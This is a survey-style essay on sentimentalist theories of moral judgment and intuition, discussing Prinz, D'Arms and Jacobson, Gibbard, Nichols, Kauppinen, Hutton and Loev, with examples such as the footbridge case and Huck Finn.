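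The way children learn morality gives Prinz's theory some further support. Parents begin correcting children before the children can reason well, and they do it largely through emotion. They threaten a spanking, withdraw affection, send the child to her room or point out the pain she has caused. Prinz argues that reasoning with a child works only by drawing on values she has already acquired in this way. This training explains how a child could acquire the sentiments his theory requires. But teaching a child through emotion doesn't show that what she learns is itself a sentiment. Praising a child for correct sums may make her fond of arithmetic, but she also learns that seven and five make twelve, which is a belief rather than a sentiment.

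Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, describes Prinz as claiming from his evidence overall that emotional responses are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, and concluding that moral judgments consist in such responses. The conclusion does not follow, because an emotion could accompany every moral judgment without constituting it. Prinz therefore has to argue that his theory explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The incest study helps him most, since a belief based on reasons should weaken when those reasons are removed. But a rationalist who thinks that some moral beliefs are self-evident would not expect them to depend on reasons either.

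### Relativism

If wrongness depends on the speaker's sentiments, "infanticide is wrong" can be true when Anna says it and false when someone from a society that practises infanticide says it. Prinz accepts this result and defends it separately, though many philosophers would consider it reason enough to reject the theory.

Prinz's evidence is the variety of moral codes. He cites a sample in which the anthropologist Peggy Reeves Sanday found cannibalism in 34% of cultures, and says that more than 80% of independent societies permit polygamy. Some of this variation may come from different circumstances or factual beliefs, but he doubts that all of it does. For example, slave owners may have believed that their slaves were less intelligent, but he points out that we do not think low intelligence would justify enslaving anyone. Scientists disagree too, but Prinz replies that better instruments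 and observations lead them to agree, and that nothing comparable settles moral disputes.

Sentimentalists could try to avoid relativism by counting only the sentiments of impartial and well-informed people, as Hume's common point of view suggests. Prinz answers that people who know the same facts still differ in temperament, and that there is no neutral way to decide whose responses are ideal. Leaving out self-interest would remove some disagreement, but he has good reason to doubt that it would remove all of it.

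Prinz argues that his theory still allows us to criticise Hitler. He says that Hitler relied partly on false beliefs about race, and that his values were pernicious, not false. People whose lives he threatened had every reason to fight him. Prinz also thinks that one moral code can be better than another by non-moral standards, such as consistency, social stability and its effects on well-being. Ramirez notes, and Prinz concedes, that such a comparison can persuade only people who care about these standards. Ramirez also questions Prinz's hope that relativism will make people more tolerant. Someone who learns that her opponents do not share her basic values might decide that argument is useless and try to force them into submission.

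Prinz's replies show that a relativist can still condemn and oppose tyrants, but not that Hitler's values were mistaken, which is what the objector wanted. Anyone who finds this intolerable has a reason to reject the metaphysical claim, but can still hold that moral judgments consist in sentiments.

### Disagreement

Suppose Anna says eating meat is wrong and her brother says it is not. If the truth of each statement depends on the speaker's own sentiments, both can be true, as when one person says "I'm hungry" and another says "I'm not". But Anna and her brother think at most one of them is right.

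Prinz answers that people who argue about morals usually share many values. Anna may get her brother to agree that cruelty is wrong and then argue about whether farming is cruel. Prinz also treats "ought" differently from "wrong". As Ramirez explains, Anna's statement that her brother ought to stop eating meat is true only if eating it is wrong by his values as well as hers. This gives her a reason to look for common ground, but she cannot truly say a contented torturer ought to stop.

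Prinz concedes that people with different basic values, as he thinks some liberals and conservatives have, may be talking past each other. Their attitudes can still clash. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Emotional Construction of Morals* gives the example of a man who thinks it his duty to kill his daughter for the sake of honour. His disapproval conflicts with the reviewer's because he wants her dead and the reviewer wants her to live. This conflict explains why they would quarrel, but not why each would call the other's statement false. On that point, Prinz has to say that people are wrong to think there is one true morality.

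Prinz's survey suggests that they might give up this belief without giving up moral language. He asked students to suppose that scientists had discovered two different kinds of thing that people call immoral, and then asked whether we should replace the word with two new ones or keep it because we react to both kinds in the same way. 75% preferred to keep "immoral", the same share as for "red", while 65% wanted to replace "beetle". So students may be willing to treat wrongness, like redness, as dependent on our reactions. But the question assumed that everyone reacts alike, so it did not test whether they would accept that an act can be wrong for one speaker and not for another.

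### "I disapprove" and "it is wrong"

Reid objected to Hume that a remark about a man's conduct is not a remark about the speaker's feelings. Prinz can largely agree. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that in calling something wrong "we convey our feelings and also aim to assert a fact". The fact is about the act, just as "the glass platform is scary" is about the platform, even though the platform is scary only because of its effect on people. This also explains how someone can say "if theft is wrong, he should return the money" without expressing disapproval of theft, which would be puzzling if moral words only expressed feelings.

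A passing emotion can also conflict with a person's own values. If Anna is tired and snaps at her son for a harmless joke, she may feel disapproval without thinking that he did wrong. Her lasting sentiments determine what is wrong by her values, so a momentary feeling can mislead her.

The two statements are harder to separate when "I disapprove" refers to the lasting sentiment. If Anna's own sentiments are the relevant ones, "I disapprove of euthanasia" and "euthanasia is wrong" are then true in exactly the same circumstances. Yet she might know that she disapproves of euthanasia and still wonder whether it is wrong. Prinz can say that she is wondering whether her disapproval rests on a false belief or conflicts with her other values. This describes much of what people do when they reconsider a moral view, but it doesn't account for the thought that all of one's values might be mistaken,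 even if they are consistent and well informed.

### What an intuition reveals on this theory

Prinz agrees with intuitionists that we have several basic moral values and can know them without inference, but he explains this without a special faculty for detecting moral facts. Our upbringing attaches emotions to killing, incest and other acts one by one, and we notice these emotions when a case arouses them. A person who is horrified at the thought of pushing the man off the footbridge is expressing a sentiment against killing that she had before she heard of the trolley, so her intuition reveals first that she has this value.

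She can also learn from it that the push is wrong, if wrongness consists in being the object of her disapprobation. This is why Prinz says that intuitions justify themselves. If wrongness is independent of her sentiments, she needs a further reason to think that they are a good guide to what is wrong.

A person's sentiments can also conflict. Prinz describes someone who learned as a child to be ashamed of homosexual desire and later becomes ashamed of that shame. This person still tends to see homosexuality as immoral but is also convinced that it is permissible, and this conviction may gradually weaken the tendency. Similarly, the utilitarian's horror at the push could express one sentiment and her verdict another, such as a strong concern for saving lives.

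An emotion may also come from something other than a sentiment about the case, such as tiredness or an earlier quarrel. It would then feel like an intuition but would not reveal a moral value. Since people often misjudge where their emotions come from, a single reaction is weak evidence of what someone values. Anger about thefts from strangers as well as friends, together with guilt about her own thefts, would be much better evidence of what Anna values.

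## Neo-sentimentalism: judging that an emotion is fitting

Prinz ties wrongness to the emotions people are disposed to have, so he has trouble explaining how someone's consistent and well-informed values could all be mistaken. Other sentimentalists avoid this problem by saying that an act is wrong if it merits certain emotions, whether or not it causes them in anyone.

In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, the American philosopher Justin D'Arms describes a gay teenager who has become convinced that being gay is no worse than being straight, but is still deeply ashamed of it because his family and society condemn it. When the teenager says that being gay isn't shameful, he can't be talking about what he or the people around him tend to feel, since he knows that he and they feel the opposite. D'Arms takes him to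 mean that shame is not a fitting response. Prinz would say that the teenager's sentiments conflict, and D'Arms can add that the shame is mistaken.

D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson coined the name "neo-sentimentalism" for the view that to judge something shameful, funny or wrong is to judge that a certain emotion towards it is fitting.

### The schema

Many neo-sentimentalists also make a claim about the values themselves, which has this form:

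X is E if and only if, and because, R is a fitting response to X.

Here E is a value, such as being funny, and R is an emotion, such as amusement. A response is fitting when its object merits it. The word "because" means that a joke is funny in virtue of amusement fitting it, and not the other way round. Being funny is then a response-dependent property, meaning that it consists in a relation to someone's responses. Prinz also treats wrongness as response-dependent, but he takes the relation to be causal.

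| Value | Emotion that fits | Who should feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Shameful | Shame | The person who did it, and perhaps people close to them |
| Funny | Amusement | Anyone |
| Wrong | Guilt and resentment | Guilt for the person who did it, resentment for others |

The schema explains why a survey would not settle some disputes. Two people may know exactly how many of their neighbours would be ashamed to back down from a fight and still disagree about whether backing down is shameful, because they disagree about whether shame is a fitting response to it.

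### Three versions

John McDowell and David Wiggins, like Prinz, compare values with colours. But McDowell thinks a valuable thing must merit our response, not merely produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls values and responses "siblings", because neither comes first. Wiggins argues that we can't identify the response without the concept of the value. To say what amusement is, we would have to mention the funny. Their explanation is therefore circular. They accept this because they think it is still informative to learn that values are essentially related to us.

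McDowell also rejects Hume's premise that a belief cannot move anyone without a separate desire. Two people may both stay faithful to their partners, one easily and the other only by fighting temptation. McDowell says that the first, unlike the second, does not see the chance of an affair as a reason to act, and that her way of seeing the situation is enough to explain what she does. A follower of Hume would reply that the two differ only in what they want.

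On Allan Gibbard's account of moral wrongness, to think that stealing is wrong is to think it rational for thieves to feel guilty and for others to resent them, unless something such as ignorance or force excuses them. To think an emotion rational is to accept norms that permit it. Gibbard regards accepting a norm as a motivational state, not a belief, and thinks this state evolved because it helped people to coordinate by talking to one another. Anna can think theft wrong while calmly drafting the club rules, because she accepts norms that permit anger at thieves.

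D'Arms and Jacobson explain values in terms of emotions. D'Arms told Scarantino that even danger depends on fear. Eating cherries isn't dangerous, even though it is possible to choke on one. An alien without emotions would understand how likely and how bad each harm was, and would adjust its behaviour to the degree of risk, but D'Arms thinks it would see no point in calling risks above some threshold dangerous. Parents who agree about the chance of concussion from heading a football can still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. On his view, they disagree about whether the risk merits fear.

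But the alien might draw such a line to avoid calculating every risk, and the parents' disagreement may be about whether to let their children head the ball. *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (Berker, 2025) also challenges the claim that nobody can give a response-independent account of when fear, pride and amusement are fitting. If someone could give one for fear, danger could explain why fear is fitting, as common sense suggests.

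### Is the intuition the emotion or the thought that it fits?

On all three versions, a person can judge an emotion fitting without feeling it. A man in mourning can recognise that a joke is funny although nothing amuses him. A person can also feel an emotion without judging it fitting. D'Arms imagines someone at a party who laughs sincerely at the boss's joke and realises afterwards that it was weak. His amusement was useful, since it pleased the boss, but the joke didn't merit it.

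Neo-sentimentalists think this gap between feeling and judgment is an advantage of their view, because it lets us use words like "shameful" to guide our emotions. D'Arms compares this guidance to running a cooling system. We can ask whether the system keeps the room at the chosen temperature, and whether we chose the right temperature. Similarly, a person can ask whether she is ashamed only of what she considers shameful, and whether she is right about what is shameful.

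The gap also leaves open what a moral intuition is. The push horrifies the utilitarian at the footbridge and seems wrong to her, but she judges that her horror is not fitting. So her intuition can't be a judgment that horror is fitting. It must be either the horror itself or an impression, which she does not accept, that the push merits horror or resentment.

D'Arms's account of fittingness supports identifying the intuition with the horror rather than with the judgment that horror is fitting. He says that to ask whether an emotion is fitting is to ask whether its object has the feature it seems to have when one feels the emotion. Amusement, for example, makes a joke seem funny, and a judgment about fittingness accepts or rejects that impression. Identifying the intuition with the judgment would also make it oddly indirect, since someone who recoils from the push is thinking about the man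 on the bridge, not about which emotions he or the push merits.

However, a rationalist could also accept this schema. They could agree that to be wrong is to merit guilt and resentment, but say that people's intuition that the push merits them is intellectual rather than emotional. Some philosophers argue from response-dependence that intuitions must be emotional, but their argument needs a further premise about how we become aware of response-dependent properties.

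### A cruel joke can be funny

Suppose someone makes a cutting joke about your friend. A good friend would be angry, not amused. D'Arms says that if you conclude from this that the joke isn't funny, you commit the moralistic fallacy, which is to treat moral reasons for or against having an emotion as evidence of whether the emotion is fitting. The joke may be both cruel and funny. Similarly, a nurse who cleans a young soldier's disfiguring wound should try not to be disgusted, for his sake, but the wound is still disgusting.

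We can make the same mistake about wrongness. Anna has a reason to let go of her resentment if it would break up the card game, but the man still cheated.

These cases are a problem for anyone who explains a fitting emotion as one that we ought to have, or have reason to have. You ought not to be amused at your friend's expense, so on that view the joke isn't funny. You can also have reason to hold an attitude that its object doesn't merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* adapts an example from Roger Crisp, in which a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. You have an excellent reason to value the mud, but it is still worthless. The wrong-kind-of-reason problem is to say which reasons bear on fittingness without relying on the value in question. It would be circular to explain what is funny by the reasons for amusement, and then identify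 those reasons as the ones that make a joke funny.

Some philosophers say the threat is a reason to want to value the mud, or to make yourself value it if you can, but not a reason to value it. They may argue that a reason for an attitude must be something you could respond to by having that attitude. But Mark Schroeder describes a man, Nate, who loves surprise parties, but only if they really surprise him. A party for Nate next door seems to be a reason for him to want to go there, yet he can't want to go for that reason, because knowing about the party would spoil the surprise.

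Another proposal is that the right reasons for an attitude are facts about its object, while the wrong ones are facts about having the attitude. This handles the mud case, but not the case of a demon who threatens to kill you unless you admire him. His threat is a fact about him, so the proposal counts it as a right reason to admire him, even though it doesn't make him admirable.

Another natural account is circular if amusement represents a joke as funny. It says that the right reasons bear on whether the emotion represents its object accurately, so it explains the funny by appeal to the funny. McDowell and Wiggins could accept this circularity, but it defeats any attempt to explain values by emotions.

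In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way take fittingness as basic and use it to explain reasons. The mud doesn't merit being valued, whatever the demon threatens, so the example no longer counts against the theory. Some critics reply that they have no understanding of fittingness before they hear the theory, so it explains little to them. The cruel joke suggests that most people do have some understanding of it, since they can ask whether the joke merits a laugh without asking whether laughing would be kind. But perhaps they can do this only because they already understand what it is for a joke to be funny, in which case fittingness hasn't explained what being funny is.

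### Rational Sentimentalism

D'Arms and Jacobson (2023), in *Rational Sentimentalism*, try to use the psychology of emotion to identify the right reasons. According to Olson's (2023) review, also titled *Rational Sentimentalism*, they provisionally list thirteen "natural emotions", including amusement, anger, disgust, envy, fear, guilt and shame, which they think occur in all cultures. They explain many of these by a goal and the urgent ways people pursue it. For example, the goal of fear is to avoid a threat, and a frightened person may flee, freeze, or kick and shout.

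Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, describes how they get from psychology to fittingness. They look at what sets off an emotion, how it feels and what it makes people do, and then work out which appraisal makes the best sense of this evidence. They conclude that anger appraises something as an offence. Whether anger is fitting therefore depends on whether there was an offence, not on whether anger would be unkind or imprudent. Psychology doesn't determine what counts as an offence, so people have to settle that by ethical argument.

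D'Arms and Jacobson apply this theory to what they call sentimental values, such as the funny, the disgusting and the shameful. They think philosophers have neglected these values by concentrating on morality. D'Arms argues that because people everywhere feel shame, those with different standards of the shameful are giving competing answers to the same question of what merits shame. So for the sentimental values, D'Arms and Jacobson don't have to concede, as Prinz did, that people with different basic values may be talking past each other. They hold that these values give reasons to human beings, but not to every rational agent.

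D'Arms and Jacobson treat morality separately because they think an act can merit guilt without being wrong. In Greek myth, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet will succeed at Troy. Even if this was what he morally ought to do, they think guilt would still be fitting, because he betrayed his child. They conclude that to feel guilt is to appraise one's own action as either a wrong or a personal betrayal, so for an act to be wrong can't simply be for it to merit guilt.

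Olson replies that every personal betrayal may be wrong in one respect, even if it is permissible overall. Agamemnon's act would then be wrong, and merit guilt, insofar as he betrayed and killed his daughter, but not insofar as he killed for the sake of his fleet. This preserves the link between guilt and wrongness, but if a sentimentalist says that an act was wrong in some respect whenever guilt seems fitting, it is hard to see what could count against the link. Gibbard has another possible reply. On his account, a wrong act must also merit other people's resentment, and it is less clear that Agamemnon's does.

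If D'Arms and Jacobson are right about guilt, a pang of guilt alone does not show whether one's act seems wrong or only disloyal. Similarly, Yao infers that they would count indignation and resentment as anger, not separate emotions. Anna's indignation would then be anger at an offence, and something else would have to make it a response to a moral wrong. These difficulties count against identifying each moral intuition with an emotion of a single natural kind, though a sentimentalist could say that an intuition is a natural emotion together with a particular thought about its object.

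### Can human nature make an emotion fitting?

D'Arms and Jacobson need to show that some anger or shame is fitting, and not just common. For anger, they appeal to a human concern about what people do and why they do it. This concern is deep, meaning that getting rid of it would be impossible or require great sacrifice, and wide, meaning that it shows up in many of our other commitments and tendencies. They claim that a concern with both features gives us genuine reasons.

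Olson objects that hostility to outsiders may also be deep and wide, but does not seem to give anyone a reason to fear foreigners. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection can undermine some human tendencies, and Olson asks why it couldn't undermine anger and the desire to retaliate. Without a test for which tendencies survive reflection, their appeal to human nature doesn't show that anger is ever fitting.

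Yao makes a related objection in a commentary on the book in *Philosophical Studies*. Someone who sincerely wonders whether she is right to care about something will rarely be satisfied to hear that she can't help caring. Yao suggests a more modest reading, on which a moral theory that people are supposed to live by should take account of what they can change. This is a sensible constraint, but it does not show that emotions we can't eliminate are sometimes fitting. Yao adds that the evidence for it would have to come from history and the study of cultures as well as from psychology.

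In *The alchemists*, Na'aman (2024) doubts that D'Arms and Jacobson can ground values in facts about human sentiments while also treating facts about those values as fundamental. If a trait is shameful because of how human beings are built, its shamefulness has a deeper explanation, but if its shamefulness is fundamental, it is unclear what the facts about human beings explain. A defender could reply that psychology explains why we have the concept of the shameful, while only ethical argument can show which traits are shameful. That would remove the conflict, but psychology would then provide less support for the claim that anything is shameful.

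Yao also doubts that psychology can identify an emotion's appraisal without relying on ethics. One could interpret anger as a response to wrongdoing, or to being obstructed by someone, rather than to an offence. Yao argues that choosing between these interpretations requires a view about when anger is appropriate, which is an ethical view.

In one of the book's own examples, Ben is ashamed of his parents, who were impoverished immigrants. Beth tells him that he shouldn't be, because he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson call this the wrong kind of reason, since it doesn't bear on whether his shame is accurate. Yao thinks Beth may mean that a person's self-esteem should depend only on what he is responsible for, and that someone with the right values would see nothing shameful here. If so, her remark is about fittingness, although she may be wrong. So the line between a moral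 complaint about an emotion and a complaint about its fit, though clear for the cruel joke, is much less clear for shame.

Yao traces these problems to McDowell's idea that nobody can fully grasp a concept such as the shameful without at least partly sharing the values that give it its point. If McDowell is right, we could not learn what merits shame from any purely psychological description of it.

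### Do children judge that emotions are fitting?

Shaun Nichols argues in *Sentimentalism naturalized* that the judgments neo-sentimentalists describe are far too complex to be everyday moral judgments. On Gibbard's account, a small child who thinks it is wrong to hit her brother must have a view about when guilt and resentment are rational. But she seems able to think that hitting is wrong well before she can think about when those emotions are rational.

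Nichols proposes that moral judgment depends on learned rules and, independently, on emotions that need not be moral, such as distress at another's suffering. A child may learn that she must not hit and that she must not talk during lessons. Hitting upsets her apart from any rule, because it hurts someone. Nichols hypothesizes that she therefore treats the rule against hitting as moral, and thinks hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said. She treats the rule about talking as a convention that the teacher could change.

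If rules and emotions are independent, we might expect them to conflict more often. Nichols answers that cultures have tried many rules, and that rules against things people already find upsetting were more likely to survive.

In *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement*, Nichols reports D'Arms's reply that this account is too simple and that children lack moral concepts although they can use some moral language, but Nichols still prefers his own account. D'Arms's reply is somewhat plausible, since a child can say that something is "fair" long before she understands fairness. But many adults who call theft wrong have never considered whether guilt is rational either, and it would be odd to deny that they have moral concepts. A neo-sentimentalist could instead apply the schema only to the property of being wrong. Just as a child can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O, she could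 think that hitting is wrong without knowing that wrongness consists in meriting guilt and resentment. This answers Nichols's objection, but the neo-sentimentalist then has to give up the claim that moral judgments are judgments about emotions.

On Nichols's account, a person can also apply a rule to a particular case without feeling anything at the time. Someone who has learned a rule against killing might call the push in the footbridge case wrong just because it breaks that rule. Her emotions would help explain why she treats the rule as a moral one, but she could judge the push wrong without feeling any horror.

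## Intuitions constituted by emotions: Kauppinen, Hutton and Loev

Prinz and the neo-sentimentalists mainly try to explain moral judgments and values. Kauppinen starts from intuitions, and his case that they are emotions begins with their role in moral argument.

### The job of an intuition

Hume observed that our reasons for acting come to an end. A man exercises to stay healthy, wants health so that he can work, works for money, and wants money for pleasure. It would be absurd to ask him why he wants pleasure. Moral arguments also end somewhere, for example at the claim that it is wrong to harm an innocent child.

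Kauppinen defines intuitions by their role. An intuition is a state that people treat as giving them some justification for a philosophical claim without inferring it from anything else, or at least as making the claim a credible starting point. The claim must be one that ordinary scientific inquiry could not establish.

This definition leaves open what kind of state an intuition is, and the answer could differ from one subject to another. It also helps him explain why some emotions are not intuitions. A camper's fear presents a bear as dangerous, but it is not an intuition, because ordinary inquiry can tell us whether bears are dangerous. He admits that this explanation is tentative, because he has no worked-out theory of which beliefs are philosophical.

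### How moral intuitions resemble others and differ from them

Like intuitions about logic and knowledge, moral intuitions arise spontaneously, and a person can have one while believing the opposite, as the utilitarian does in the footbridge case. Both kinds of intuition are also compelling, in that they seem to present the facts themselves. You may be equally sure that Rome is the capital of Italy and that nothing can be blue and green all over, but you seem to see for yourself only that the second is true.

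Kauppinen thinks moral intuitions differ from other intuitions in how they feel and in what they make people do. As a teenager he read descriptions of torture in books about the Holocaust, and it struck him that torture is wrong. The experience gripped him in a way that recognising a valid inference does not. Strong moral intuitions can come with clenched fists and a racing heart. Moral intuitions also vary in how they feel. A man to whom it seems wrong that he paid for sex may feel quite unlike someone struck by the wrongness of torture.

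A person can hold a moral opinion before having the feeling that goes with it. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, says he already believed that the bombing of Hiroshima was wrong. When he reads survivors' accounts of people whose skin hung from them and whose faces had burned away, the bombing appears wrong to him, which is a very different experience from believing that it was, and he becomes more confident in his belief.

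Intuitions motivate people, which is easiest to see when an intuition conflicts with a belief. When it seems to Kauppinen that he ought to give to a beggar in the rain, he also feels a pull to give, even though he still believes that such gifts create the wrong incentives and may leave beggars worse off.

His other example is from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that he ought to turn Jim in, and paddles off to do so. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had and the only one he has now. Huck then lies to the slave-hunters to protect Jim. Kauppinen suggests that turning Jim in didn't seem right to Huck, even though he believed he ought to do it.

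### The argument to the best explanation

Kauppinen argues from these features to the claim that moral intuitions are emotions:

1. A moral intuition presents things as being a certain way, so it can be accurate or inaccurate.
2. It can also move a person to act, without help from a separate desire.
3. A purely cognitive state, such as a belief, cannot do this.
4. So a moral intuition is not purely cognitive. It isn't a mere urge either, since an urge cannot be accurate or inaccurate.
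5. Emotions both present things as being a certain way and move people to act.
6. So the best explanation is that moral intuitions are emotions.

Emotions would explain the other features too. Nobody chooses to be indignant, and indignation can persist despite a contrary belief. Horror, contempt and shame feel different and lead to different actions. If it seems to someone that he has done something depraved, he may be ashamed and hide, whereas if it seems to him that he has treated someone unjustly, he may resent himself and try to make amends.

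Kauppinen also thinks that philosophers rely on emotions more than they admit. He quotes an interview in which T. M. Scanlon thinks about assisted suicide by imagining himself wounded on a battlefield, begging a medic for morphine as the enemy approaches. Scanlon would be angry if the medic refused because God forbids it, and he is similarly indignant at a state that forbids others to help him die. This shows that a careful philosopher may consult his indignation, although Scanlon's anger could also come from a prior judgment that the refusal is unjust.

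The features that moral intuitions share with other intuitions give the argument little support. Cecchini (2022), in *Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?*, points out that emotions arise automatically and hold our attention, which would explain why intuitions do too. But he thinks a quick, confident belief would explain this equally well. Quick beliefs fit the utilitarian less well, because she would then believe both that the push is right and that it is wrong. Still, the case for emotion depends mostly on how moral intuitions feel and on their power to motivate.

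Premise 3 is a version of Hume's claim that reason alone cannot move us, so anyone who rejects that claim will reject this argument. A rationalist who accepts it can deny premise 2 and say that an intellectual seeming moves people only because they also want to do what is right. Kauppinen gives this explanation of how some moral beliefs move people. But it fits Huck's case poorly, because he believes that turning Jim in is right, so a desire to do right should have made him do it.

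It is less clear that Huck has a moral intuition at all. He is fond of Jim, and after hearing those words he might find it painful to betray him even if it did not seem wrong. Pity could likewise make someone want to give to a beggar without making it seem to them that they should. The argument therefore needs an account of how moral emotions differ from affection and pity.

### What makes an emotion moral

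Kauppinen uses "sentiment" in the same sense as Prinz. He thinks a moral sentiment combines a disposition to praise or blame someone with an expectation that everyone share this disposition. That is why he counts his anger at the driver who cuts in front of him as moral, but not his resentment of slow drivers. Having the expectation means being disposed to blame people who don't blame the driver and to praise those who do.

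The expectation doesn't depend on an authority or on what other people expect, which distinguishes it from support for a social custom. It also doesn't include a belief that the driver did wrong. If it did, the emotion would rest on a moral belief and could not be the starting point for one. Prinz risked this circularity when he described moral anger as a response to injustice. Kauppinen avoids it by defining the expectation in terms of further emotions.

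He adds that people should ideally feel moral sentiments from Hume's common point of view. It would be odd to expect everyone to share a reaction that depends on one's own interests, since others could share it only by chance.

On this account, several responses together make up the experience of wrongness, such as anger at the driver and anger at a passenger who shrugs off what the driver did. But someone who reads the footbridge case alone may be horrified by the push at once, although nobody in the story has failed to share her horror. At most she is disposed to blame anyone who doesn't share it, and an inactive disposition doesn't feel like anything. This is awkward for Kauppinen, who holds that an emotion presents its object through the way it feels. He can reply that her expectation that others share the horror changes the horror itself, so that it seems required by the push and not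 a quirk of hers. That may be true, but it would then be hard to tell by introspection whether the expectation is there.

The definition may also include too much. A music lover may despise a band's fans, and anyone who tolerates those fans, without thinking that any of these people are doing anything morally wrong. Huck's case suggests that the definition may also exclude too much. Since he thinks he ought to turn Jim in, he might not blame another boy who felt no discomfort about doing it. If so, Huck's discomfort is not a moral emotion by this definition, and he is no longer an example of someone moved by a moral intuition.

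### A utilitarian watches *Roots*

Hutton considers cases in which an experience changes someone's moral outlook. He defines a moral experience as the state on which a person bases a moral belief that she reaches neither by inference nor by intellectual intuition.

His main example, from the philosopher Richard Werner, is Fred, a utilitarian who changes his mind about slavery while watching *Roots*. Fred had already thought carefully about the objection that his theory would sometimes permit slavery, and had accepted that it would. The series convinces him that slavery is obviously wrong, so he gives up his version of the theory.

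Fred cannot have inferred this from his principles, which imply the opposite. He had already considered the alternatives, so Hutton thinks it unlikely that the series reminded him of a principle he had missed. Nicholas Sturgeon has suggested that Fred unconsciously held anti-utilitarian principles all along. Hutton finds it uncharitable to attribute contradictory beliefs to everyone who abandons one ethical view for another. But many people plausibly do have inconsistent moral views, so Sturgeon's explanation remains possible.

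Hutton then imagines two other people who start with Fred's opinions.

| Person | What the person does | Feels emotion? | Sees and hears the events? | Has a moral experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | Watches the series | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barney | Watches the series | No | Yes | No |
| Wilma | Reads the novel | Yes | No | Yes |

Barney understands what the characters think and feel, but he lacks the normal ability to respond with feelings of his own. Hutton expects Barney to keep his view of slavery, citing evidence that people with this deficit struggle to make moral judgments independently of authority unless they have rules to apply. Wilma sees only words on a page, but the horror and sorrow she feels while reading change her mind, as the series changed Fred's.

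The moral experience therefore follows the emotion rather than the perception, and Hutton finds the same pattern in the case of Pius, who condemns all sex outside marriage. Pius comes to admire the couple next door, then learns that they are unmarried because one of them cannot get a divorce, and finds that he can't condemn them. He would probably have concluded that they were living in sin if he had felt nothing for them, but he would still have changed his mind if he had become their friend entirely by letter.

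### Emotion or moral perception?

Hutton uses these examples against philosophers who think that people literally perceive wrongness, along with the shapes and sounds of what is happening. These philosophers can explain the cases of Fred and Barney by saying that emotion causes the perception, but Wilma's case is a problem for them because she doesn't see or hear any slavery.

They might say that she perceives its wrongness in imagination. Hutton develops this reply from Jennifer Church's theory that people perceive what is obligatory by imagining how a situation could continue, within the limits of what they already think permissible. But Wilma's principles permit a society in which drugs stop slaves from suffering and their labour does great good. If her principles limit what she can imagine as permissible, she cannot learn by imagining that society that slavery is wrong there too.

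Another suggestion is that emotion only draws people's attention to ordinary facts, and that they base their new belief on those facts. A flood may change someone's mind in this way if they had overlooked the suffering that climate change causes. But Fred already knew that slavery causes profound suffering, and he thought that good enough consequences could outweigh it.

Wilma's case is strong evidence against moral perception, but Barney's is weaker. Hutton argues that because Barney would form no new belief, we have no reason to think he has a moral experience. Yet the utilitarian at the footbridge keeps her belief and still has an intuition that conflicts with it. So even if Barney's opinion of slavery stayed the same, slavery might have seemed wrong to him while he watched.

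The examples are also weaker evidence against intellectual intuition than against perception, since Wilma could have an intellectual intuition while reading. Hutton replies that Fred's and Pius's new verdicts conflict with the abstract principles they find plausible. He adds that a rationalist would need the more complicated explanation that emotion triggers the intuition. But a rationalist can hold that we also have intellectual intuitions about particular cases, and it wouldn't be surprising if some of those conflicted with our principles.

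Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, is more sympathetic to the idea that emotions cause moral perceptions. In the essay "A Hanging", George Orwell describes seeing a condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell writes that he then saw, for the first time, the wrongness of cutting a life short. Hutton suggests that emotion may have altered what Orwell saw. He compares this to the way people hear a distorted recording of a sentence, which sounds like meaningless whistling until they have heard the original, after which they hear words in it.

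He earlier said that there was no evidence that emotions could produce moral perceptions. He now cites a good deal of evidence that emotions alter perception, but still calls this a promising hypothesis, because the emotions in these studies may have changed only what people attended to. If the hypothesis is true, emotion sometimes causes a moral experience without constituting it, which would weaken his argument that a separate perception is unnecessary. It would make less difference to the footbridge case, where people imagine the push rather than see it. Hutton, in *Unreliable Emotions & Ethical Knowledge*, continues to defend basing moral beliefs directly on emotions, provided that people learn to notice signs that an emotion is misleading.

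McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, also gives perception a larger role. She defines moral experience as experience that presents morally significant features in a privileged way, and thinks that perceptual states with "an affective assist" might qualify. She notes that verdicts on cases are usually about types of act. When people say that a doctor may not kill one patient to save five, they have no particular doctor in mind, whereas someone who witnesses a particular act can learn from it that acts of that type are wrong. If so, Orwell's experience may differ in kind from an intuition about the footbridge, and showing that one is an emotion would not show that the other is. Wilma's case is the best link between them, because she responds to a description.

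Hutton lists Sabine Roeser and Jonathan Dancy among the few philosophers who think that moral intuitions are emotions. Kauppinen does not share Roeser's view that these emotions partly consist of judgments. He also objects to Sabine Döring's description of emotions as "affective perceptions". He argues that perceiving a property requires an experience caused by that property, and he thinks that values do not cause emotions in this way.

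### A feeling that something is true

*Affectivism about intuitions* (Loev 2022) extends the claim to all intuitions, including those about logic. One example is De Morgan's law, that the negation of a disjunction is the conjunction of the negations. For instance, denying that it is raining or snowing means saying that it isn't raining and it isn't snowing. Someone who reads the abstract version may need to think for a while before it suddenly seems true.

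According to Loev, an intuition is a mild emotion. Just as fear presents a bear as dangerous and pushes us to run, an intuition presents a proposition as true and pushes us to agree with it. The feeling that something is true is slightly positive, while the feeling that something is false, such as that two and two make five, is slightly negative. Both are epistemic feelings, like the feeling of having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

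One argument for this view is that intuitions can fade. Many people find it intuitive that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, although Russell's paradox shows this is false. The intuition may remain for a while after they learn the proof and then disappear with study, as a phobia may disappear with treatment. But two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal however often we measure them. In this respect, intuitions are more like emotions than perceptions. They also differ from beliefs, because someone who accepts the proof no longer believes the claim even while it still seems true.

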